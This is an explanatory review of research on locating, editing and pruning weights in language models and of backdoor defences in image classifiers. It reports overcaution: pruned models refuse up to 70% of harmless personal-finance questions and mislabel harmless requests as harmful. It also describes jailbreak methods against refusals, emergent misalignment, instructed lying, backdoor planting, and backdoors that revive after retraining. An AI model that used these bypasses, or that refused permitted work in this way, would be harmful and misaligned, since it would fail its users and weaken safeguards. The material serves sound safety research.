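Bayazit and colleagues hypothesize that a limited subset of a model's weights encodes each piece of knowledge, and they call the deleted weights a knowledge-critical subnetwork. Training the mask again from another random start finds mostly different weights, which suggests that there is no single such subset for each fact. Three masks for the same facts had only about 3.7% of their combined weights in common, and masks for three different sets of facts had 3.6% in common. Both figures are far above what random masks of this size would share, but they are nearly equal, so the common weights probably have little to do with any particular fact.

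Deleting only the weights common to all three runs raised perplexity on the target facts by 8, compared with 379 for a typical single mask. Deleting every weight chosen in any run raised it by 1,984. This larger deletion also raised perplexity on other facts by 45, so some of its effect was general damage. But the other two masks could not have added so much if the first had already removed everything that produced the target facts.

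The choice of layers was flexible too. Across four sets of facts, masks confined to the top three of GPT-2-small's 12 layers raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,185 on average, and masks over the top six raised it by 870. Results within each group varied so widely that the difference means little. Deleting any one of many small sets of weights evidently disrupts the same facts, so no single run identifies where the model stores them.

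### How ROME and MEMIT overwrite a fact

ROME, or rank-one model editing, replaces a fact instead of deleting it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first used a method called causal tracing to look for the activity that carries a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle". They ran it again with random noise added to the representation of "The Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single internal state from the first run, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points.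 At the same token, restoring neuron-block outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

They concluded that neuron blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject, and that later attention heads copy the result to the end of the sentence. On this view the second weight matrix of a neuron block, W, acts as a lookup table. Its input is a key k, a list of activations that stands for the subject, and its output is a value that stands for what the model knows about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the key over several short texts ending in the subject's name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

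new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is exactly v. Other subjects are affected to the extent that their keys resemble k. If C were the identity matrix and k were (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) would notice nothing, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60% of the change. C⁻¹ reduces this spillover for the keys that are common in ordinary text.

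*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes many facts at once and divides the change among several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J. It computes the matrix with the smallest total error over old and new associations. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7% of the facts, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

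### One mask that cancels many edits

An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer, which leaves open what became of the old one. In May 2026 Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, in *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), investigated this by training a mask over the edited matrix. They used one mask for thousands of edits. Each training example came with its own edited matrix, and the same mask multiplied all of them, so training could not tailor it to one fact. The loss was

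β × KL divergence from the original model + max(0, share of weights deleted − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − log(p/q))

where p is the probability of the original answer, q is that of the new answer and β is a weighting. The last term vanishes once the original answer is about 20 times as likely as the new one. The middle term vanishes when the mask deletes no more than a tenth of the matrix. Deleted weights become zero and do not return to their values from before the edit, so the mask does not work by restoring the old matrix.

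Holmov and colleagues trained a mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each applied separately, and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask for the last edited layer, and tested it on a different 1,000. They count an edit as reversed when the original answer is again more likely than the new one. Before masking, this was true of at most 1.7% of ROME edits and 7.2% of MEMIT edits.

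| | Share of layer deleted | Reversed, training edits | Reversed, new edits | Top answer same as original model's, new edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

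The training and test edits covered the same ten relations, such as a person's native language. On ten relations absent from training, the ROME masks still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

The masks did little harm to general performance. In GPT-2 XL, editing with ROME had raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and the mask undid some of this damage by lowering it to 25.7. Masking did the most harm in LLaMA-3.2 edited with MEMIT, where perplexity rose from 10.8 after editing to 12.5 after masking.

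Much cruder methods can also reverse ROME edits. Zeroing the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most reversed over 90% of the edits in both models tested. The trained mask deletes a third as many weights, and in GPT-2 XL only 18% of those had changed by a large amount. As in Bayazit's experiments, deleting individual weights worked better than deleting whole neurons, which required removing nearly the entire layer.

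To explain the reversals, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each component raises an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited neuron block raised the new answer's score about 35 times as much as it had raised the original answer's score before the edit. Attention in later layers then added much more to the new answer's score, while later neuron blocks behaved much as before. The mask removed the extra contribution from attention. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT write an amplified signal to which later attention layers give more weight, so that it outweighs the original fact without erasing it. They call this overattention and believe it is how edits succeed.

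The outvoting is well supported, but the claim about attention is less so. A head's contribution depends on how strongly it attends to a position and how large the signal there is. If ROME writes a signal 35 times as large, heads that attend exactly as before will carry more of it forward, as ROME's designers expected. Removing the signal at its source would then shrink the attention contributions even if the heads' attention patterns had never changed.

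A last experiment kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the masked weights are necessary for editing. Since more than a third of the edits still succeeded, "important" would be more accurate than "necessary". A random mask of the same size would also have been a useful comparison.

### What deletion and recovery can prove

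A successful deletion shows that the model needed those weights to give the answer under the test conditions. The model might still give the answer to a differently worded question or after some fine-tuning, and Bayazit's results do not rule out either possibility. No number of failed attempts to find surviving knowledge can prove that it is gone, because a better attempt might find it.

One mask that brings back the original fact is enough to prove that the fact was still in the network, provided that the mask did not supply it. The results on new edits mostly rule that out, because the mask's training included no answers for those edits, and a pattern of deletions in one layer could hardly contain the answers to 1,700 unfamiliar prompts. It is also unsurprising that facts survive ROME, which changes one matrix and leaves every other layer alone. In unlearning terms, these edits suppress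 the original facts rather than remove them.

However, the recovered knowledge was often weak even before editing. GPT-2 XL originally gave the correct answers an average probability of only 0.045. After editing with ROME, it gave the new answers an average probability of 0.87.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, had found signs that the original fact survives editing, without changing the weights. They put text that mentions the original answer before the question, such as a short encyclopedia entry about it. LLaMA-3-8B gave the new answer to the plain question after every ROME edit in their test, but with the encyclopedia entry it returned to the original answer in 55% of cases (53% for MEMIT). They traced the reversals mainly to particular attention heads in later layers, and reported a similar pattern in models that had undergone unlearning.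 This is weaker evidence than the mask gives, because the model could be copying the original answer from the prompt. The percentages are also inflated, because the test set kept only cases that had shown such a reversal.

### Whether locating a fact helps to change it

ROME's designers used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit, and took the edits' success as evidence for their account of where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this account by tracing 652 individual facts in GPT-J. Many seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then edited each fact at several layers and compared how well each edit worked with how strong the trace was at that layer.

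At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. This may be partly because ROME's success had little room to vary, averaging above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and goals, for which the choice of layer explained much less, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was no more useful when the goal was to erase a fact by making its right answer improbable, which is closer to unlearning than replacing the fact is.

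They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in other layers. Causal tracing would then correctly show where a fact passes through the network but still be a poor guide to where to edit. Holmov's amplified signal could plausibly cause this overriding. The experiments covered short English statements of fact in two models of up to 6 billion weights, and Hase and colleagues warn against extending the result much further.

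Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a stronger conclusion from a different behaviour, truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Earlier work had used linear probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and had made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed correction to them. The same kind of correction did much less at random heads, which seemed to confirm that truthfulness was located in the chosen ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best correction they could find for each set of heads. With these trained corrections, random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the probes. The chosen heads had originally done better because the crude correction happened to suit them.

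Deletion is a stricter test of where a fact is stored than correction, because it can't write anything new into the model. Deleting random weights did little to Bayazit's target facts, but the equivalent of Wang and Veitch's comparison would use the best mask that training can find elsewhere in the network. The repeated runs come close to this, since they produced largely separate sets of weights, each of which suppressed the same facts. So for deletion too, success at one location is poor evidence that the knowledge is only there.

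## Gradient scores that select weights to delete: compliance with harmful requests

Using gradient scores to choose which weights to delete takes less compute than training a mask. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used such scores in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* to test whether a chat model's ability to answer harmful requests depends on a small set of weights.

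### Estimating the effect of a deletion

Deleting a weight w changes it by −w. If ∂L/∂w is the gradient of the loss L for that weight, then

change in loss ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w

Suppose a weight w is 0.5 and the gradient of the loss L with respect to w, measured on a harmful response, is −2. Deleting the weight should then raise the loss by about 1, which would cut the probability of that response to about 37% of its former value. The absolute value of this estimated change, |w × ∂L/∂w|, is used to rank weights by importance. A large weight scores low if its gradient is almost zero, as does a tiny weight even if its gradient is steep.

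Orgad and colleagues score each weight by w × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss on harmful responses. The score comes from SNIP, a 2019 method for compressing networks, which uses only the score's size. Orgad and colleagues also use its sign, because a strongly negative score means that deleting the weight would make the harmful responses less likely. They list the fraction q of weights with the most negative scores. They also score the weights on ordinary text and list the fraction p with the largest scores of either sign, because a weight with a strong influence in either direction is worth protecting. They then delete the weights that are on the harmful list but not on the ordinary one.

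Take four weights, with a cut-off of −0.5 for the harmful list and 0.5 for the ordinary list.

| Weight | Value | Gradient, harmful text | Score, harmful text | Size of score, ordinary text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 0.01 | Deleted |
| B | 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.90 | Kept, because ordinary text depends on it |
| C | 0.4 | +2 | +0.8 | 0.02 | Kept, because it makes harmful text less likely |
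| D | 0.05 | −4 | −0.2 | 0.01 | Kept, because it has little effect |

A ranking by size alone would have deleted C as well as A, and so undone part of the benefit.

### Weights that matter only together

Besides extrapolating from a very small change, the estimate treats each weight separately, and weights can back each other up. Suppose that two units inside a network have outputs h₁ and h₂, and that a later unit computes

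y = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

with h₁ = h₂ = 1. The sum is 2, so a small change to either unit leaves y at 1. Both gradients are zero, and both units come last in the ranking. Deleting either one also leaves y at 1. But deleting both takes y to 0, so the behaviour depends entirely on a pair of units that look useless one at a time.

A more exact calculation at the same point would not help, because all derivatives of y are zero there. Recomputing the scores after each deletion would reveal the importance of h₂, but only once something had removed h₁. Trained masks that use random gates have a better chance, since some draws switch off both units.

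Researchers often compute the scores only once. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which applies a similar selection rule to a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, deletes 1,000 weights together without recomputing the scores. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a weight is irrelevant, and a behaviour could survive pruning if other weights can take over producing it. The scores are best used to choose candidate weights, and the experimenter still has to delete them and test the effect.

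### Pruning three chat models

Orgad and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 14 and 32 billion weights. Their harmful examples were 412 requests from the public AdvBench collection, with answers from a version of each model that they had stopped from refusing. The ordinary examples were 412 instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, excluding any that touched on safety. They chose p and q using another 100 AdvBench requests, aiming for little harmful output and high accuracy on trivia questions. With these settings, they deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or at most about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

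For the main tests, the researchers took requests from a different collection, in five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. These models normally refuse such requests, so the researchers had to get past the refusal to measure the models' ability to answer. They prefilled the answer with the opening words of a compliant one, disabled refusal inside the model, or did both.

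With both together, pruning roughly halved Llama's score, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.13 and the 32-billion-weight one 0.46. Results were much better on AdvBench requests, which resemble the ones used to select the weights. Among settings that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than ten percentage points, the best reduced harmfulness on AdvBench by 97% in Llama and by 97% and 92% in the two Qwen models. Choosing the best of many settings inflates these figures, but the gap also suggests that the deletion works less well on unfamiliar requests.

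Two controls support the ranking. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size, in the same parts of the network, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Deleting the next-ranked weights instead of the top ones reduced harmfulness, but by less, especially under the strongest attack. The top weights are therefore more important than the rest, but deleting others can also disrupt harmful answers. Similarly, different training runs of masks for single facts found largely different weights.

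Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the method could isolate any ability. They selected weights by their scores on trivia answers and deleted them. Harmful output then fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy, so the method could not separate general factual recall from harmful output. General factual recall is a much broader target than the dozen or so facts that masks had removed from GPT-2.

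### Shared weights across kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms depend on the same weights by selecting weights using one category of harm and testing the pruned model on another. They left out examples that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost every other, even with refusal disabled and the answer prefilled. The weights selected for different harm categories also overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with those selected for trivia. A developer might therefore be able to suppress a kind of harm without having examples of it.

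The shared weights are spread across many layers. In Llama, deleting only the selected weights in layers 2 to 17, half of the network, matched the effect of deleting all of them, but deleting those in any one quarter had a much weaker effect. In the Qwen models, even deleting those in half the layers did not match the full effect. Refusal was more concentrated, so safety behaviour can also depend on few weights.

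Safety training may make a model's harmful behaviour separable from its other abilities. Under prefilling, with at most five points of trivia accuracy lost, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the chat version of Llama but by only 48% in the version without chat and safety training. Orgad and colleagues then studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. With refusal disabled, the answer prefilled and up to ten points of accuracy lost, pruning reduced harmfulness by 39% in the checkpoint trained to imitate good answers, and by 94% in the checkpoint from the next stage, which trained the model to prefer acceptable answers to unacceptable ones.

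The Qwen models complicate this explanation. Under prefilling, harmful answers were almost as separable from general ability in the 14-billion-weight version without chat training as in the chat version, with reductions of 94% and 96%. The version without chat training already refused many harmful requests, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that its original training data contained refusals. They acknowledge that only a controlled training experiment could establish the cause. Size may also matter. Among the Qwen chat models, they could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion weights, could do so only with a significant loss of general ability at 7 billion, and separated them best at 14 and 32 billion.

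### What ordinary users would lose

Pruning slightly reduced general ability. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and perplexity rose by less than a tenth in both. On standard tests, the pruned models lost the most in instruction following, partly because they refuse more often.

Standard tests don't show how much more often the pruned models refuse. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about personal finance, a subject in which models also learn to refuse some requests. Llama refused 2% of them before pruning and 70% afterwards. The two Qwen models still answered most of them, but the smaller one began with an apology in 73% of cases and the larger one in 46%. Neither had done so before pruning. So in everyday use, much of the apparent loss of harmful ability may be a stronger tendency to refuse. Increased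 refusal can't explain the whole effect, because harmfulness also fell when refusal was disabled. In that condition, the pruned models often wrote incoherent or repetitive text.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models lost the ability to produce harmful content but could still recognise and explain it, which is true only with prefilling. Without it, the smaller pruned Qwen model refused 91% of questions that only asked whether a request was harmful, and both models they tested refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. With prefilling, the models could still explain harm, but their explanations got worse, falling from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen. Llama also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. A company that wanted to use the pruned model to moderate content would first have to stop it from refusing.

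### Jailbreaks and further training

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The table gives StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning for five more kinds of jailbreak. Orgad and colleagues left out cases where the jailbreak did not work on the unpruned model.

| | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 14B | Qwen, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in encoded text | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
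| Suffix found by automated search | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Translated request with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning almost eliminated harmful answers to most prompt-based attacks. The exception was Llama when the prompt contained many invented examples. With up to four examples, the pruned model's score stayed below 0.01, but with 16 it reached 0.245, slightly above the unpruned model's 0.218. A long enough prompt evidently brought back much of the behaviour that pruning had suppressed.

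The scoring method affected this result. A common measure counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so it would count the pruned models' gibberish as a success. StrongREJECT avoids that error because its score also depends on whether the answer is specific and relevant.

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions produced the most worrying result. On direct English requests, without any attack, the larger Qwen model scored 0.095 before pruning and 0.013 after. Harmless fine-tuning then raised the pruned model's score to 0.153, above the original model's. The pruned Llama model also ended above its original score, at 0.036 against 0.026. The fine-tuning data contained nothing meant to teach harmful behaviour, so the models are unlikely to have learned it from scratch. A customer who fine-tunes a pruned model for a harmless purpose could undo the protection by accident.

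Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 30 harmful requests with answers. They describe the harmful ability as largely restored in the main text and partially restored in the appendix, a difference that depends on how the answers are scored. StrongREJECT gave high marks to some answers that had the form of a harmful response, with numbered steps and the right vocabulary, but contained nothing usable. A second model, asked to rate from 1 to 10 how useful each answer would be to a malicious person, gave unpruned models a median of 9 and gave pruned ones more low scores. Thirty examples could hardly teach a model everything it needs for five kinds of harm, so pruning must have suppressed most of the knowledge rather than removed it. Orgad and colleagues present their results as insight into how models work, not as a defence ready for use.

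They also tried pruning before harmful training instead of after it. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area, such as medicine, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. For each area, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model, collected its bad answers to 1,000 new prompts, and used those answers to select weights to delete from the original. When they fine-tuned the pruned original on the same area, it learned to give bad advice there just as well, but the misbehaviour spread much less to other subjects. Deleting the weights selected for harmful compliance reduced this spread only occasionally, so harmful compliance and emergent misalignment seem to depend on different weights.

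### Scores from activity instead of gradients

Gradients are not the only cheap basis for a score. In October 2026 Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, described a method that only runs the model forwards. Their main target was lying on instruction. They wrote pairs of prompts, based on 25 general-knowledge questions in the simplest case, in which one prompt asks for a false answer and the other for a true one. For each input to a weight matrix they measured its average activity under the false-answer prompts, n_F, and under the true-answer prompts, n_T. A weight w on that input gets the score

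|w| × (0.27 × n_F − 0.73 × n_T)

which is positive only if the input is at least 2.7 times as active when the model has been told to lie. The method then shrinks, deletes or slightly reverses the 4% of weights in each matrix with the highest scores.

Such a score is not directly tied to the output, so it may select weights that make no difference to the answer. But it avoids the failure that occurs when two units are redundant. If h₁ and h₂ are both active under instructions to lie and inactive otherwise, the weights that carry their outputs get high scores even though the gradients are zero.

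The edit raised the share of honest answers in all five models on a test in which the system prompt instructs the model to deceive the user. The share rose from 31% to 88% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 81% to 91% in Falcon3-3B, which gained the least. The edit beat the best alternative for each model by 2 to 8 percentage points on this test, and by 0.5 to 10 points on a second test graded only by keyword matching. The paper's averages for its own method do not match these per-model figures, so the per-model figures are safer to use.

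A separate edit, meant to stop the model from following instructions to write sexist answers, lowered the rate of such answers from 58% to 24%. Adding an instruction to be fair, without the edit, lowered it to 30%, and combining the two lowered it to 12%. An operator who controls the system prompt could therefore get much of the benefit without changing the weights.

Most of the 4% did not need editing. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights had inputs that passed the 2.7 threshold, and editing just the weights with positive scores worked as well as editing the full set. This smaller share is still at least a hundred times the share that Orgad and colleagues deleted. Ranking weights by activity under only one kind of prompt at least doubled perplexity, which confirms that the method needs to contrast two kinds. Listing the top weights for each kind of prompt separately and subtracting one list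 from the other gave 14 points less honesty than the combined score. Orgad and colleagues subtract lists in the same way, though with gradient scores, so a combined score might improve their results too.

The edit often reduced harmless invention as well as lying. When asked to write false statements for stories, role-play or counterfactuals, four of the five models complied less often, by 8 to 29 points, usually because they corrected the falsehood. Llama's compliance in role-play fell from 98% to 54%. In a further experiment, edits built from prompts that ask for wrong answers in a fictional setting reduced lying by 22 points, compared with 14 for edits built from plain instructions to lie. The method therefore seems to find weights that respond to any instruction to say something false, whatever the motive. The edit did not change how often the model lied when it was pressured but not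 told to lie.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues assume that nobody can modify the edited weights, so their results apply only to attackers who are limited to writing prompts. Protection against prompts was uneven. When the conversation already contained a false answer from the model, the edited models were on average 14 points less honest than models with the best alternative treatment.

### Scores that choose which weights to update

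A score can also determine which weights further training may change. The purpose is to spare other abilities, although researchers have also restricted updates to make relearning harder. At each step the rule is

new w = w − s × m × ∂U/∂w

where U is an unlearning loss, s is the step size, and the mask value m is 1 for selected weights and 0 for the rest. Here the natural score is the size of the gradient alone, without the factor w. Deletion moves a weight all the way to zero, so its effect depends on how large the weight was, while one training step moves it only a little. The first-order estimate is also more reliable over so short a distance.

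*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) describes how SalUn applies this idea to image generators. These generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. SalUn uses prompts for the unwanted concept to compute how strongly each weight affects the error in the predicted noise. It then fine-tunes only the weights whose gradient exceeds a threshold. It selects this set of weights, called a mask, once, before training begins.

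A fixed mask becomes outdated because the gradients change as the weights do. In the example with y = min(1, h₁ + h₂), both gradients start at zero, so the mask would freeze the weights behind h₁ and h₂. If updates elsewhere in the network brought the sum below 1, both gradients would become 1, but the mask would still freeze those weights. Mansi and colleagues report that the number of neurons SalUn's criterion would select changes after every step of fine-tuning.

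Their own method, TRuST, recomputes the mask throughout training. It uses the gradient of a score for how well the image matches the prompt, rather than the error in the predicted noise, because the score relates more directly to the concept. TRuST can target combinations of concepts as well as single ones. For example, a developer may want a generator that can draw a child or a beer but will not draw a child drinking beer. Deleting the neurons for either concept would remove too much.

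Mansi and colleagues report that TRuST cut the success rate of attacks, including adaptive ones and fixed sets of prompts, by a factor of up to 14. It needed up to 22 times fewer training steps than earlier methods and barely changed the quality of other images. Recomputing the mask explains only part of these gains. When Mansi and colleagues recomputed the mask but kept the criterion based on predicted noise, unlearning took more than five times as many steps and eight times as long as with the new criterion. TRuST also adds new training losses, so comparing it with SalUn does not isolate the effect of recomputing the mask.

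## Neuron masks against backdoors in image classifiers

A backdoor is a rule that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with a small part of its training data. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. In a standard example called BadNets, the attacker adds a small checkerboard to the corner of some training photographs and labels them all "plane". The trained classifier still recognises cats and ships, but it labels almost any picture with the checkerboard "plane".

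Backdoors make a cleaner test of masks than toxicity or harmful advice, because researchers know exactly what the unwanted behaviour is. They measure it by the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class, so they don't need a second model to judge the output. Image classifiers also take little enough compute to train that researchers can train one again without the backdoor and compare the treated model with it.

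### Training a mask without examples of the behaviour

Researchers trained masks against toxic text or a fact using examples of what they wanted to remove. Someone who downloads a backdoored classifier has no such examples, because only the attacker knows the trigger. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) trained a mask on ordinary images alone.

Wu and Wang's method, ANP, exploits the sensitivity of backdoored models to small changes in their weights and biases. Wu and Wang multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias, a constant added to its weighted sum, by 1 + ξ. They then used gradients to find small values of δ and ξ that made the model misclassify ordinary images. Backdoored models made more errors than a clean model under changes of the same size. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's class, although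 none of the images contained the trigger.

Wu and Wang's explanation is that the neurons behind the backdoor are inactive on ordinary images but easy to activate. Suppose such a neuron outputs zero unless the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is positive. If the weighted inputs sum to 1 on an ordinary image and the bias is −1, the total is 0 and the neuron is inactive. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% makes the total 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so the neuron activates as if the trigger were present.

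ANP gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights and leaves its bias alone. Training looks for the mask that minimises

α × loss(m) + (1 − α) × max over δ and ξ of loss(m, δ, ξ)

where both losses are for ordinary images. In the second loss, each neuron's weights are multiplied by m + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ limited to the range from −ε to ε. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4. In the example, setting m to 0 means that the same perturbation gives only 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the neuron stays silent.

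Each round of training takes one gradient step to find a damaging perturbation and another to adjust the mask against it. After 2,000 rounds, the method prunes neurons with mask values below 0.2 and resets the other mask values to 1. When Wu and Wang trained a mask without the perturbation, using only the first term of the loss, no mask value came close to zero and the backdoor kept working throughout training.

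They tested ANP on ResNet-18, a classifier with 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The mask has only 4,810 values, one per neuron, so 500 ordinary images were enough to train it. The table gives percentages before and after pruning.

| Trigger | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (BadNets) | 99.97 → 0.45 | 93.73 → 90.20 |
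| Noise blended into the image | 100.0 → 0.46 | 94.82 → 93.44 |
| Different pattern for each image, one target class | 98.49 → 0.88 | 93.89 → 92.62 |
| Different pattern for each image, target depends on true class | 92.88 → 0.86 | 94.10 → 92.79 |
| Checkerboards, added only to images of the target class | 99.94 → 3.98 | 93.78 → 92.67 |
| Wave pattern, added only to images of the target class | 94.26 → 0.28 | 93.64 → 93.40 |

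Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 images could suppress the backdoors almost as well, but only with a step size that lowered accuracy by 7 points. With 50 images, ANP still reduced attack success to between 0.2% and 5.7%, but accuracy fell by about 6.5 points.

The method pruned few neurons. It removed 233, about 5% of the total, against the blended-noise backdoor. In a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in an early layer cut attack success from 99.99% to 0.43% and barely affected accuracy, so a backdoor can evidently depend on a very small part of a network. Pruning 150 neurons in a later layer left attack success at 4.42% and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

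A more thorough search for damaging perturbations sometimes made the result worse. With ten gradient steps per round instead of one, the method pruned 296 neurons but left the blended-noise backdoor working on 31% of triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images was still 94%, so a defender who did not know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. Wu and Wang say the backdoor survived because a strong enough perturbation makes many harmless neurons look suspicious too. They suggest choosing the settings by testing them on a known backdoor, and found that the same settings worked well across several attacks.

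Wu and Wang say they removed the backdoors, but they measured attack success only with the original triggers and did not retrain the pruned models.

### Backdoors that return after brief retraining

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran that missing test on ANP and four other defences. Of those four, I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the model on ordinary images in different ways, while BTI reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to correctly classify images that contain it.

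After each defence, Min and colleagues retrained the model for five passes over 1,000 images, one to ten of which contained the trigger and had the attacker's label. They used so few triggered images so that a clean model would learn little of the backdoor from them. For comparison, they retrained a clean model in the same way, along with one treated by "exact purification", which fine-tunes on images with the real trigger and correct labels. A defender could do this only if they knew the trigger.

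The table gives attack success before and after retraining, in percent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PAM is Min and colleagues' own remedy.

| | Checkerboard | Blended noise | Image-specific pattern | Target-class images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
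| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.8 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |
| PAM | 1.14 → 3.90 | 1.67 → 2.69 | 1.24 → 3.31 | 4.92 → 8.31 |

The five existing defences had therefore suppressed the backdoors without removing them. New learning can't explain the difference, because the clean model saw the same images and learned almost nothing from them. However, some backdoors returned only weakly or not at all. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data instead of 5%, the blended-noise backdoor stayed below 1% after ANP and retraining, and a few backdoors in larger classifiers recovered to less than 25%.

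Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the surviving backdoor inside defended models. They picked out the neurons whose activity the trigger changed most, then measured how similar their activity on triggered images was to that in the original backdoored model. For each layer, they computed

(similarity of defended model − similarity of clean model) / (1 − similarity of clean model)

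and averaged the results, so a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. If the clean model's similarity were 0.4 and the defended model's 0.85, the score would be 0.75. Defended models kept high scores even when attack success was close to zero. By itself, this means only that the neurons still respond to the trigger, and later layers might ignore them. But both teams also revived backdoors without changing any weights, by slightly altering the triggered images.

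### Moving further from the backdoored model

Min and colleagues' explanation is that most defences stop too close to the backdoored model. They tested this by mixing the weights of the two models,

(1 − t) × W₀ + t × W₁

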